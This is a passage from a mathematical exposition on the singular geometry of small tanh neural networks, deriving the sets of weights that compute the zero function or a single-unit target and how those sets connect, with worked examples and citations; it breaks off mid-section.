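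The third guarantee of Hironaka's theorem is a change of variables to a normal crossing. A set has normal crossings if, near each of its points, it is a union of coordinate hyperplanes in suitable smooth coordinates. In the plane these hyperplanes are the coordinate axes, so ab = 0 already has normal crossings and needs no resolution. The cusp does not have normal crossings, and neither does the parabola with its tangent line.

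The hidden-bias network does need a change of variables, because its line b = c = 0 is not a plane in three-dimensional space. One substitution is enough. Put c = bu. Then bx + c = b(x + u), and the loss becomes

K = a²b² · ½E[(tanh(b(x + u))/b)²].

The last factor is positive everywhere, with the limiting value ½(u² + 1/3) at b = 0, so in the coordinates (a, b, u) the zero set of K consists of the planes a = 0 and b = 0, which cross normally. These coordinates cover every direction of approach to the line except b = 0, which the substitution b = cu handles in the same way.

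The new coordinate u is the ratio c/b. At a true setting such as (2, 0, 0), this ratio is undefined, so in the new coordinates the setting becomes a line of points (2, 0, u), one for each direction from which b and c can approach zero. The substitution y = x²z in the curve above worked the same way.

### Critical points of the loss

A critical point of K is a point where the gradient of K is zero. For the zero target, the derivative with respect to a is

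∂K/∂a = a(1 − tanh(b)/b).

The bracket is positive unless b = 0, so every critical point has a = 0 or b = 0. The critical points therefore form exactly the cross, whose only singular point is the origin.

A critical point can lie outside the true set. With the target tanh(x), the origin is not a true setting, but it is a critical point because neither weight affects the output to first order at a = b = 0. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) note in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* that whenever the activation is zero at 0, the setting with all weights zero is critical for every target and loss function.

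Amari and colleagues call the model singular on the whole cross because every point on it is a critical point of the parametrisation, the map that takes the weights (a, b) to the function a tanh(bx). At a critical point, the derivatives with respect to a and b, which are tanh(bx) and ax(1 − tanh²(bx)), are linearly dependent as functions of x. At (2, 0) they are 0 and 2x, and at (0, 3) they are tanh(3x) and 0, so each point has only one independent derivative. The origin has none, because both derivatives are 0 there. In this sense (2, 0) is singular, although the true set is a straight line near that point.

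### The cone of functions

The word "singular" can also refer to the set of functions {a tanh(bx)}, in which the whole cross has collapsed into a single point. To get a picture of this set, label each function by three numbers taken from its Taylor series,

p = ab, q = ab³, r = ab⁵.

The numbers p, q and r satisfy pr = q². This equation describes a cone, because multiplying p, q and r by the same number preserves it. The nonzero functions of the network fill the half of the cone where p and q have the same sign, since q/p = b². Every setting with ab = 0 maps to the tip (0, 0, 0).

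The picture is accurate only while b stays bounded. The function 0.01 tanh(100x) never exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, but it has q = 10,000, so it lies far from the tip in these coordinates. The cone shape does not depend on the coordinates. Any multiple of a tanh(bx) has the same form, so the set consists of straight lines through the zero function.

Removing the zero function splits the set into two pieces, the increasing functions and the decreasing ones. The set is two-dimensional around every other function. If it were also a surface around the zero function, removing that one point would leave it connected, so the zero function is a singular point. This proof fails with two inputs because the remaining functions form a single piece, as described earlier.

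The argument from tangent directions works for any number of inputs. For each b > 0, the line of functions a tanh(bx) leaves zero in the direction of tanh(bx). These directions are linearly independent for different b, a fact that Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* uses, so there are infinitely many independent directions at zero. A smooth surface would have only two. The sum tanh(x) + tanh(2x), for instance, is not on the cone, because it has p = 3, q = 9 and r = 33, which gives pr = 99 and q² = 81.

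For the tanh unit, the true set and the set of functions are both singular, but in other models only one of them is. A linear unit abx also has the cross as its true set for the zero target, but its functions form a straight line. The reverse happens in a cone model that Amari and colleagues study, where the data have a normal distribution with mean (ξ, ξ cos θ, ξ sin θ). The weights are ξ, which sets the distance from the tip of the cone, and the angle θ. If the true mean is zero, the true set is ξ = 0 with θ free, which is a smooth manifold, but the set of distributions is singular there because it has the tip of the cone at that point.

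Shahverdi and colleagues use two plane curves to separate the singular points of a set from the critical points of its parametrisation:

- (t² − 1, t(t² − 1)) crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at t = −1 and again at t = 1. Its derivative is never zero, so the parametrisation has no critical point even though the curve has a singular one.
- (t², t³) is the cusp. It visits every point only once, and its derivative is zero at t = 0.

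They also give the map t → t³, which has zero derivative at 0 although its image is the whole line. So neither kind of point implies the other. Cusps do occur in statistical models. Amari and colleagues find one by mixing two normal distributions in fixed, unequal proportions while keeping the overall mean fixed. As the distance u between the two centres passes through zero, the leading coefficients of the log density change like u² and u³.

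Graziani (2026) proves in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* that, for networks whose activation is a power of its input, the set of functions they can produce, together with its limits, is always a cone with the zero function at its tip. The tip is smooth only if the network can produce, or approximate, every polynomial of the relevant degree. This is because, much as for tanh, the directions leaving the tip span the whole space of these polynomials.

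Idle units cause singular points elsewhere in the set of functions. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the widths and on a polynomial activation, every function the network can compute with some hidden units switched off is a singular point of this set. When a unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the function, and each choice of them gives another direction in which the function can change as the output weight moves away from zero. Together these directions span more dimensions than the set of functions has.

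They left open whether all singular points arise in this way, and Graziani shows that some do not. The counterexample uses a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, two outputs and squaring as the activation. It computes the pair (u², v²), where u = x² + y² and v = x² − y². Since u² − v² = (2xy)², the network can build the same pair from u and v, from u and 2xy, or from v and 2xy, if it may use complex weights. The directions available at two of these settings together span at least nine dimensions, but the set of functions has only eight, so the function is a singular point. No unit is idle or redundant at any of the three settings, and the derivative of the parametrisation has full rank there, apart from the rescalings that leave the function unchanged, so examining one setting alone does not reveal the singular point, as with the curve that crosses itself.

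## Two tanh units and the zero function

With two hidden units and no biases, the network is

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x),

and each setting (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) is a point in four-dimensional space. The target is again the zero function. Both units can be idle, and since each can be idle in two ways, this gives four combinations. Two working units can also cancel each other, as in 2 tanh(3x) − 2 tanh(3x). One might suspect that two differently shaped curves could cancel as well, but the Taylor series rules this out.

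### From infinitely many equations to two

Adding the series of the two units and collecting powers of x gives

f(x) = g₀x − (1/3)g₁x³ + (2/15)g₂x⁵ − (17/315)g₃x⁷ + …,

where g_k = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + a₂b₂^(2k+1).

As with one unit, f is the zero function exactly when every coefficient is zero. The numbers 1, −1/3, 2/15 and so on come from tanh itself. Washino and Takahashi, in *On the Proof of Lemmata in the Statistical Model*, write the one in front of g_k as

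2^(2k+2) (2^(2k+2) − 1) B_(2k+2) / (2k+2)!,

where B_(2k+2) is a Bernoulli number. Bernoulli numbers with an even index are never zero, so no equation drops out, and a true setting must satisfy g_k = 0 for every k.

That is infinitely many equations for four unknowns. Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that finitely many of them have the same solutions, but it doesn't say how many. Here two are enough, because of the recurrence

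g_(k+1) = (b₁² + b₂²)g_k − b₁²b₂² g_(k−1).

Multiplying out the first product gives the two terms of g_(k+1) and two unwanted terms, a₁b₁^(2k+1)b₂² and a₂b₂^(2k+1)b₁², which the second product cancels. So if g₀ and g₁ are both zero, every later g_k is zero too.

For the setting (1, 2, −2, 1), g₀ = 2 − 2 = 0 and g₁ = 8 − 2 = 6. The recurrence then gives g₂ = 5·6 − 4·0 = 30 and g₃ = 5·30 − 4·6 = 126, which matches the direct calculation 2⁷ − 2 = 126. The condition g₀ = 0 alone does not make the function zero. Here tanh(2x) − 2 tanh(x) has zero slope at x = 0, but it equals −0.559 at x = 1.

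For this target, then, replacing tanh with its Taylor series up to the cubic term, z − z³/3, does not change the two units' true set.

### The six planes

Subtracting b₁² times the first equation from the second eliminates a₁:

g₁ − b₁²g₀ = a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²).

At a true setting the left side is zero, so a₂ = 0, b₂ = 0, b₂ = b₁ or b₂ = −b₁. Each case simplifies the remaining equation, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0:

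- If a₂ = 0 or b₂ = 0, it becomes a₁b₁ = 0, so the other unit is idle too.
- If b₂ = b₁, it becomes b₁(a₁ + a₂) = 0. Either both input weights are zero, or a₂ = −a₁.
- If b₂ = −b₁, it becomes b₁(a₁ − a₂) = 0. Either both input weights are zero, or a₂ = a₁.

The true set is therefore the union of six planes through the origin.

| Plane | Free weights | Why the output is zero |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = a₂ = 0 | b₁, b₂ | both units are idle because their output weights are zero |
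| b₁ = b₂ = 0 | a₁, a₂ | both units are idle because their input weights are zero |
| a₁ = b₂ = 0 | b₁, a₂ | unit 1 has a zero output weight, unit 2 a zero input weight |
| b₁ = a₂ = 0 | a₁, b₂ | unit 1 has a zero input weight, unit 2 a zero output weight |
| a₂ = −a₁, b₂ = b₁ | a₁, b₁ | the units compute the same curve, and the network subtracts one from the other |
| a₂ = a₁, b₂ = −b₁ | a₁, b₁ | the units compute opposite curves, and the network adds them |

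Swapping the two units exchanges the planes a₁ = b₂ = 0 and b₁ = a₂ = 0 and maps each of the others to itself. Reversing the signs of both weights in one unit exchanges the two cancelling planes.

*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) uses the term "zero-type" for groups of units that cancel because their input weights are equal and their output weights sum to zero. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call these "zero groups" and list the sign change of an odd activation as a separate symmetry. Combining a zero group with this sign change gives the plane with b₂ = −b₁.

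The output is zero on all six planes, but the hidden units behave differently across them. Theiss and colleagues compare two inputs x and x′ by multiplying each hidden unit's responses to them and adding the products. This sum does not involve the output weights, and it is always zero on the plane b₁ = b₂ = 0, where neither unit responds to any input. At (5, 1, −5, 1), on a cancelling plane, it equals 2 tanh(x) tanh(x′), which is 1.16 for x = x′ = 1. Someone who recorded only the hidden activity there could conclude that the network was computing something.

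### Where the planes meet

Two planes through the origin must share a line in three dimensions, but in four dimensions they may share only the origin. The table gives the intersection of each of the 15 pairs. Points are written as (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂), and t is any real number.

| | b₁ = b₂ = 0 | a₁ = b₂ = 0 | b₁ = a₂ = 0 | a₂ = −a₁, b₂ = b₁ | a₂ = a₁, b₂ = −b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁ = a₂ = 0** | origin | (0, t, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, t) | (0, t, 0, t) | (0, t, 0, −t) |
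| **b₁ = b₂ = 0** | | (0, 0, t, 0) | (t, 0, 0, 0) | (t, 0, −t, 0) | (t, 0, t, 0) |
| **a₁ = b₂ = 0** | | | origin | origin | origin |
| **b₁ = a₂ = 0** | | | | origin | origin |
| **a₂ = −a₁, b₂ = b₁** | | | | | origin |

Eight pairs of planes meet in a line, and the other seven pairs meet only at the origin. The planes a₁ = a₂ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 0 each meet every one of the other four planes in a line, which accounts for all eight lines.

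Away from the origin, each of the eight lines belongs to exactly two planes, which cross there at right angles. At (0, 2, 0, 0), for example, one can change either a₂ or b₂ and stay in the true set, but not both. Near this point, the set is the cross a₂b₂ = 0, extended along the b₁ direction. By the test with tangent directions, every point of the eight lines is singular. The rest of the true set is smooth.

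The gradients of g₀ and g₁ give the same answer on every plane except b₁ = b₂ = 0. The gradient of g₁ is zero everywhere on that plane because the input weights appear in g₁ only as cubes. At smooth points of the plane, such as (1, 0, 2, 0), one has to use the functions b₁ and b₂ instead.

Farrugia-Roberts proves that if half of the hidden units in a tanh network with biases are enough to compute its function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two settings that compute that function. Two segments are enough here because every plane contains the origin. A path can also avoid the origin, for instance by passing through a₁ = a₂ = 0 on the way from the plane a₁ = b₂ = 0 to a cancelling plane.

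### The picture on a small sphere

Near the origin all six planes come together, and four dimensions make this hard to draw. A small sphere around the origin makes it easier. The sphere is the set of points with

a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂² = r²,

and each plane cuts it in a circle. If the true set were a smooth surface near the origin, it would cut a small enough sphere in a single closed curve, close to a circle. Instead there are six circles. Each of the eight lines passes through the sphere at two opposite points, so the circles cross at 16 points.

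These six circles all lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, which can be unrolled onto paper. The equation g₀ = 0 is the same as

(a₁ + b₁)² + (a₂ + b₂)² = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²,

because the two sides differ by 4g₀. On the sphere they add up to 2r², so each side equals r². The pair (a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂) is then a point on a circle of radius r, at some angle φ, and (a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂) is a point on another such circle, at an angle ψ. The two angles specify the setting completely.

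Now draw a square with φ along the bottom and ψ up the side, both from 0° to 360°. Opposite edges represent the same angles, so a line that leaves the square at one edge comes back at the opposite one. On this square the six circles are straight lines:

| Plane | Line on the square |
|---|---|
| b₁ = b₂ = 0 | ψ = φ |
| a₁ = a₂ = 0 | ψ = φ + 180° |
| b₁ = a₂ = 0 | ψ = −φ |
| a₂ = a₁, b₂ = −b₁ | ψ = 90° − φ |
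| a₁ = b₂ = 0 | ψ = 180° − φ |
| a₂ = −a₁, b₂ = b₁ | ψ = 270° − φ |

Two lines rise and four fall. Each rising line meets each falling line twice, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 crossing points. Lines that rise are parallel to each other, as are lines that fall, so they never meet. The one pair of rising lines and six pairs of falling lines give the seven pairs of planes that share only the origin.

The circles form a connected network, so the true set stays connected when the origin is removed, just as a smooth surface does when a point is removed. But we can tell from the number of circles that the origin is singular.

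The whole torus corresponds to the three-dimensional cone a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, which is the true set for two linear units, with σ(z) = z. For tanh, the cubic equation leaves only the six planes inside this cone.

### Washino and Takahashi's calculation

Washino and Takahashi obtained the same list by computer algebra. They used a Gröbner basis, which is an equivalent system of polynomial equations that an algorithm computes so that some of the equations contain fewer unknowns, much as Gaussian elimination puts linear equations into triangular form. They gave Mathematica the two polynomials g₀ and g₁ and asked it to eliminate a₁. In the present notation, the answer was

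a₂b₂(b₁² − b₂²) = 0,

which is the factorisation above with the opposite sign. They then went through the cases by hand and listed the solutions as five families, the last with a double sign that covers both cancelling planes.

They also used the program to find how many equations are needed. For two units, it expressed g₂ as a combination of g₀ and g₁, in agreement with the recurrence, and did the same for g₃. They proved the general case with a longer recurrence that expresses g_(k+1) in terms of g₀, g₁ and g_(k−1). For three units, the direct computation did not finish, so they rewrote the problem in terms of the two-unit polynomials, which Mathematica could solve. The solution showed that g₀, g₁ and g₂ are enough.

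### Two shorter proofs

The equations g₀ = g₁ = 0 are useful because they are polynomials, but the list of planes also follows without them. Suppose that all four weights are nonzero and that b₁ and b₂ differ in absolute value. We can arrange that b₁ > b₂ > 0 by swapping the units and changing signs if necessary.

One argument lets x take complex values. At x = πi/(2b₁), tanh(b₁x) becomes infinite while tanh(b₂x) stays finite, so their combination cannot be zero everywhere. For b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1, this point is πi/4, where tanh(x) equals i. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) uses such points, called poles, to show that a tanh network without redundant units cannot be identically zero.

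The other argument uses only real inputs and proves a slightly stronger result. As x increases from zero, the ratio tanh(b₁x)/tanh(b₂x) falls steadily from b₁/b₂ towards 1. The network's output is zero at x only if this ratio equals −a₂/a₁, which happens for at most one positive x. For example, the only positive zero of tanh(2x) − 1.5 tanh(x) is x = 0.658.

So if the output is zero at two inputs of different nonzero sizes, such as 0.5 and 1, it is zero at every input, and the setting lies on one of the six planes. Two noise-free observations at such inputs would therefore be enough to define the true set, instead of the whole interval [−1, 1]. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* shows that, for a tanh network with biases and P weights in total, almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs is enough to determine its function. A network with two hidden units and all its biases has P =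 7, so this guarantee requires 15 inputs.

### Other activations

The activation affects the equations g_k = 0 only through which powers occur in its series. Kurumadani tabulates these powers for several functions. The series for sine and arctangent, like that for tanh, contain every odd power and no even ones, so two units with either activation have the same six planes as their true set.

The swish function contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its first two equations are

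a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁² + a₂b₂² = 0.

Subtracting b₁ times the first equation from the second gives a₂b₂(b₂ − b₁) = 0. The factor b₂ + b₁ no longer appears, so the plane a₂ = a₁, b₂ = −b₁ drops out and the other five planes remain.

That sixth plane exists only because tanh is odd, and a tiny change to the activation removes it. With tanh(z) + 0.01z², two units with equal output weights a and opposite input weights ±b produce 0.02ab²x², which is not zero. *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions* (Zhang, 2024) proves a more general result for networks without biases. For any analytic activation with σ(0) = 0, an arbitrarily small change is enough to remove, within a given bounded region of weights, every solution that depends on special properties such as oddness. The remaining solutions form finitely many linear subspaces.

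### Biases, and more inputs, outputs and units

If the units have hidden biases c₁ and c₂ and the network has an output bias d, there are seven weights. The true set still has six branches, but they no longer have equal dimensions:

- With both units idle, there are four branches, each of dimension four. Some of them are curved. If b₁ = b₂ = 0, for example, the output bias must be d = −a₁ tanh(c₁) − a₂ tanh(c₂).
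- With working units that cancel, there are two branches, each of dimension three. The units must now agree, up to sign, in their hidden biases as well as their input weights, which costs one more condition. In addition, d must be zero.

Several inputs or outputs also make the dimensions unequal. With N inputs, M outputs and no biases, each unit has N input weights and M output weights. The branch where all output weights are zero then has dimension 2N, the branch where all input weights are zero has dimension 2M, and the other four have dimension N + M. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives an example with two outputs, in which two added units have the same input weights and opposite output weights, for any output weights of the first.

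For H units with one input and one output, H equations are enough. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, writes the system as the output weights multiplied by a matrix of powers of the input weights and reduces that matrix to triangular form. With two units, the last equation of the triangular system is a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²) = 0 again, up to sign. With three units it is

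a₃b₃(b₃² − b₁²)(b₃² − b₂²) = 0,

so the third unit is either idle or has the same input weight, up to sign, as one of the others.

The solutions are again subspaces through the origin, and we can count them by dividing the units into idle ones and groups that cancel. An idle unit leaves one weight free. A cancelling group of q units leaves q weights free: the shared size of the input weights and all but one of the output weights. With H units, every subspace therefore has dimension H in a space of dimension 2H. There are two lines for one unit, six planes for two units, 24 three-dimensional subspaces for three, and 116 four-dimensional subspaces for four.

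## Two tanh units and a one-unit target

Now let the data come from a single tanh unit, A tanh(Bx) with A and B both nonzero, while the network keeps its two hidden units. The running example has A = 2 and B = 1, so a setting (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) is true when

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) = 2 tanh(x) for every x.

One unit can produce this target alone, so the second is not needed. The set of true weights consists of twelve lines, compared with six planes for the zero function. The lines cross at twelve points and contain a single closed loop.

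### Why differently shaped units cannot combine

Two units with other input weights can approximate the target near x = 0. The network 0.2 tanh(2x) + 3.2 tanh(x/2) has the same x and x³ terms in its Taylor series as 2 tanh(x). The two functions differ by 0.001 at x = 0.3 and by 0.148 at x = 1.

No combination of this kind can be exact, because the functions tanh(βx) for different positive β are linearly independent: a sum

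c₁ tanh(β₁x) + c₂ tanh(β₂x) + … + c_k tanh(β_k x)

is the zero function only if every coefficient c is zero. Farrugia-Roberts takes this property from a lemma in Héctor Sussmann's 1992 paper on the uniqueness of network weights.

The argument with complex inputs from the previous section proves linear independence for any number of functions. At some complex x, the function with the largest β becomes infinite while the others stay finite, so its coefficient must be zero. We can then drop that function and repeat the argument for the rest.

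Another proof uses real inputs. As x grows, every tanh(βx) approaches 1, so if a combination of these functions is zero everywhere, its coefficients must add up to zero. The same combination of the functions 1 − tanh(βx) is then zero as well. These functions shrink at different rates, roughly like 2e^(−2βx). At x = 5, for example, 1 − tanh(x) is 0.00009 and 1 − tanh(2x) is 0.000000004. The function with the smallest β shrinks most slowly, so the others eventually become too small to cancel it, and its coefficient must be zero. Repeating this step with the remaining functions shows that their coefficients are zero too. Zhang proves more generally that functions are linearly independent if one can order them so that each becomes negligible compared with the one before.

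Bioli and colleagues need a stronger version for their manifold theorem, one that allows hidden biases, derivatives of tanh, and coefficients that are polynomials in x. A polynomial coefficient could be zero at the point where its function becomes infinite, so one such point isn't enough to show that the coefficient is zero everywhere. They therefore find infinitely many points where only one of the units becomes infinite, because a polynomial that is zero at infinitely many points is zero everywhere.

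### The twelve lines

Since a tanh(bx) = −a tanh(−bx), we can rewrite every unit to have a positive input weight, except units with input weight zero, which output zero. The functions tanh(bx) for different positive b are linearly independent, so the total output weight for each positive input weight must be the same on both sides of the equation. The right side is 2 tanh(x), so at least one hidden unit must have input weight 1 or −1.

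Suppose only one unit contributes to the output. It has to produce 2 tanh(x), so its weights are (2, 1) or (−2, −1). The other unit must output zero, so its output weight or its input weight is zero. There are two choices for which unit contributes, two for the signs of its weights, and two for which of the other unit's weights is zero, which gives eight lines.

If both units have input weight 1 or −1, they jointly reproduce the target unit exactly when their output weights, each multiplied by its unit's input weight, add up to 2. The input weights have four possible combinations of signs, and each gives one line of true weights.

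In the table, t is any real number.

| | The four lines |
|---|---|
| One unit idle, with output weight zero | (2, 1, 0, t), (−2, −1, 0, t), (0, t, 2, 1), (0, t, −2, −1) |
| One unit idle, with input weight zero | (2, 1, t, 0), (−2, −1, t, 0), (t, 0, 2, 1), (t, 0, −2, −1) |
| Target unit split | (t, 1, 2 − t, 1), (t, 1, t − 2, −1), (t, −1, t + 2, 1), (t, −1, −t − 2, −1) |

On the first split line, t = 0.5 gives 0.5 tanh(x) + 1.5 tanh(x) and t = 1002 gives 1002 tanh(x) − 1000 tanh(x), both of which equal 2 tanh(x). A two-unit network can therefore fit this target exactly with arbitrarily large weights, while a one-unit network has only two true settings of its weights.

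Washino and Takahashi reach the same list through polynomials. They treat the target as a third unit on the other side of the equation, and their result for three units then says that three Taylor coefficients are enough:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = AB, a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = AB³, a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵ = AB⁵.

The third equation is necessary, because 0.2 tanh(2x) + 3.2 tanh(x/2) satisfies the first two. (The left side of the third equals 6.5 for that network, not 2.) The recurrence from the previous section expresses the fifth-power sum through the other two, which leads to

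AB(B² − b₁²)(B² − b₂²) = 0.

So b₁ or b₂ equals ±B. If b₁ = ±B, the remaining equations reduce to a₂b₂(B² − b₂²) = 0, and setting each of the three factors to zero gives one row of the table. Washino and Takahashi write the solutions as five families with double signs, which expand to the twelve lines.

### The twelve crossing points

The two ways of being idle can occur together. At (2, 1, 0, 0), unit 2 has both weights equal to zero, and the line (2, 1, 0, t) meets the line (2, 1, t, 0). There are four points of this type:

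(2, 1, 0, 0), (−2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 1), (0, 0, −2, −1).

A unit can also be idle while its input weight matches the target's. At (2, 1, 0, 1), unit 2 has the right shape but its share of the output is zero, so the point lies on the idle line (2, 1, 0, t) and on the split line (t, 1, 2 − t, 1). There are eight such points:

(2, 1, 0, 1), (2, 1, 0, −1), (−2, −1, 0, 1), (−2, −1, 0, −1),
(0, 1, 2, 1), (0, −1, 2, 1), (0, 1, −2, −1), (0, −1, −2, −1).

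No other pair of lines meets. Two split lines can't meet because they differ in the sign of an input weight. A split line has no zero input weight, so it can't meet an idle line on which the idle unit's input weight is zero. Two idle lines can't meet if they have different working units, or if the working unit's weights have opposite signs on the two lines.

Exactly two lines pass through each crossing point, and they are perpendicular. At (2, 1, 0, 0), the weights stay in the true set if either a₂ or b₂ changes alone. At (2, 1, 0, 1), they stay in it if b₂ changes or if output weight moves from one unit to the other. Making both changes at once takes the weights out of the set, so all twelve points are singular by the tangent-direction test. Near every other point in the set, the set is a straight line. Each crossing is therefore the same X shape in a plane that one unit produces for the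 zero function, but the plane now lies in four-dimensional space.

The gradients of the three polynomials can find some of these points by calculation. A line in four dimensions should have 4 − 1 = 3 independent gradients. Along (2, 1, 0, t), the component in the b₂ direction is always zero, and the other components form a 3 × 3 matrix with determinant

4t(t² − 1)².

It is zero exactly at t = 0, 1 and −1, the three crossing points on that line. Along (2, 1, t, 0), the gradients are dependent only at t = 0, which is again correct. The test is misleading on the split lines, because only two gradients are independent at every point there, although the lines are smooth. Showing that (t, 1, 2 − t, 1) is smooth between its crossing points requires the functions b₁ − 1, b₂ − 1 and a₁ + a₂ − 2 instead. The missing gradient also makes the loss unusually flat beside the split lines.

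### One loop

A drawing of the two input weights alone shows how the lines fit together. With b₁ along the horizontal axis and b₂ along the vertical one, the four lines with a zero output weight become

b₁ = 1, b₁ = −1, b₂ = 1 and b₂ = −1.

They form a noughts-and-crosses grid with a square in the middle. Two of them cross at the corner (1, 1) in the drawing but not in the full space, where one passes through (2, 1, 0, 1) and the other through (0, 1, 2, 1), which have different output weights. The split line with both input weights equal to 1 connects these two points. It appears as a single point in the drawing because its input weights never change. Each of the other corners is also a split line that appears as a point.

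Going once around the square therefore means alternating between sides and corners:

(2, 1, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 2, 1) → (0, −1, 2, 1) → (−2, −1, 0, 1) → (−2, −1, 0, −1) → (0, −1, −2, −1) → (0, 1, −2, −1) → (2, 1, 0, −1) → (2, 1, 0, 1).

The arrows alternate between split lines and lines with a zero output weight, starting with a split line. Each stretch of split line has length 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and each side of the square has length 2, so the total length is about 19.3.

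The four lines with a zero input weight also look like points in the drawing. They cross the loop at the midpoints of its sides, for example at (2, 1, 0, 0). The loop thus passes through all twelve crossing points, and every line meets the loop, so the true set is connected. Removing the loop leaves two half-lines of each of the twelve lines. These 24 half-lines run off to infinity without meeting one another, so there is no second loop.

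For general A and B, the split stretches have length √2|A| and the sides 2|B|. As A approaches zero, the split stretches shrink to points and the loop flattens into a square in the plane a₁ = a₂ = 0, one of the six planes that make up the true set for the zero function.

### Swapping the units and reversing the signs

The settings (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) differ only in which unit does the work. The straight line between them leaves the true set. Its midpoint is (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which computes 2 tanh(x/2) and returns 0.924 at x = 1, where the target is 1.523. But three straight segments inside the true set connect them:

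1. (2, 1, 0, 0) → (2, 1, 0, 1). Unit 2 has output weight zero, so its input weight can rise from 0 to 1 without any effect.
2. (2, 1, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 2, 1). Both units now compute tanh(x), and the output weight moves from the first to the second.
3. (0, 1, 2, 1) → (0, 0, 2, 1). Unit 1 has become idle, and its input weight can return to 0.

The path has length 4.83, compared with 3.16 for the straight line. Farrugia-Roberts calls this a blank-exchange manoeuvre, where a blank unit is one whose weights are all zero.

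Reversing both signs of unit 1, from (2, 1, 0, 0) to (−2, −1, 0, 0), takes five segments:

The path goes from (2, 1, 0, 0) through (2, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2, 1), (0, −1, 2, 1) and (−2, −1, 0, 1) to (−2, −1, 0, 0).

First, unit 1's output weight goes to 0 as unit 2 takes over producing the target. While that output weight is 0, unit 1's input weight goes from 1 through 0 to −1. Unit 1's output weight then returns to its original size with the opposite sign, and unit 2's output weight returns to 0. This path covers exactly half of the loop. The other half is an equally long alternative in which unit 2 has input weight −1.

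With one unit, every path from (2, 1) to (−2, −1) passes through the zero function, where the loss for this target is 0.477. Adding a second unit allows a path along which the loss stays at zero.

### Connected sets in larger networks

Farrugia-Roberts proves that the same moves work in tanh networks of any width. The theorem covers networks with hidden and output biases, and extends to any number of inputs and outputs. If a weight setting has at least one redundant unit, paths made of finitely many straight segments connect all the settings that compute the same function. Without a redundant unit, these settings can be disconnected. For example, 3 tanh(x) + tanh(2x) needs both units, and its eight true settings are isolated points.

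The proof first makes a redundant unit blank, then uses it as temporary storage. To swap two working units, it moves the first into the blank unit, the second into the first's place, and the stored unit into the second's place. Each move takes three segments, so the swap takes nine. Rearranging many units can take many such moves.

If the target needs at most half of the hidden units, there are enough spare units to move all the working units at the same time. This gives the previous section's bound of seven segments, which holds however wide the network is. The odd-numbered segments change the output weights (and the output bias, if there is one), while the even-numbered segments change the input weights and hidden biases of units whose output weights are zero.

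Two units and a one-unit target just meet this condition, and some pairs of settings do require all seven segments. Getting from (2, 1, 5, 0) to (−2, −1, 5, 0) requires reducing a₂ from 5 to 0, following the five-segment path above, and raising a₂ back to 5. No shorter path exists, because a straight segment in the true set has to stay on one branch, and the shortest chain of crossing branches between these two settings contains seven. Adding biases doesn't shorten the path, since they enlarge some of the branches without creating new crossings between the others. The theorem's bound of seven is therefore the best possible for two units.

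### Three ways to add a unit

Fukumizu and Amari approached these sets from the other direction. They started with a smaller network and asked how to embed it in a larger one, that is, how to add a hidden unit without changing the function. Their networks have biases, and they define three embeddings:

- Give the new unit output weight zero and any input weight and bias.
- Give the new unit input weight zero, any bias w and any output weight v, and subtract the constant v tanh(w) from the output bias.
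- Replace an existing unit by two copies, and multiply its output weight by λ in one copy and by 1 − λ in the other, for any real number λ.

Without biases, these embeddings turn the single unit (2, 1) into the lines (2, 1, 0, t), (2, 1, t, 0) and (2λ, 1, 2 − 2λ, 1), one from each row of the table. Swapping the units and reversing their signs produces all the other lines. These operations combine in eight ways, but each line has only four different images, because reversing the signs of the idle unit maps an idle line to itself, and swapping the units maps the split line to itself. This gives 3 × 4 = 12 lines in total. In the drawing of the input weights, the eight combinations are the rotations and reflections of the square.

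Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, extend the embeddings to networks with more layers and to several added units. They call the three embeddings inactive propagation (output weight zero), inactive units (input weight zero) and unit replication (splitting). They note that, by Sussmann's work, these are essentially the only possibilities for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts's description of the full set agrees when exactly one unit is redundant. When two or more are redundant, those units can also cancel each other, as they do for the zero function.

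With biases, the three kinds of branch no longer have the same dimension. An idle unit gives a plane or a curved surface, as a single unit with both biases does for the zero function. A split unit still has only λ free, which gives a line. The twelve lines become four planes, four curved surfaces and four lines. Each surface meets one of the planes along a line, and each split line passes through two of the planes. Each branch still meets the same other branches, so the set still has one loop that cannot shrink to a point within it.

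Adding inputs or outputs enlarges the idle branches, as it does for the zero function. Splitting leaves one free number for each output, since the two copies can divide the weight for each output differently.

More hidden units also increase the number of branches. With three units, one input and one output, and no biases, the true set for 2 tanh(x) consists of 68 planes in six-dimensional space:

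- On 36 of them, one unit does the work, and the other two together produce the zero function in one of the six ways from the previous section.
- On 24, two units share the work and the third is idle.
- On the remaining 8, all three units share the work.

### When the activation is not odd

Seven of the twelve lines depend on tanh being odd. With the activation tanh(z) + 0.01z² from the previous section, reversing both signs of a unit changes its function. For the target unit with weights (2, 1), the remaining true settings are five lines:

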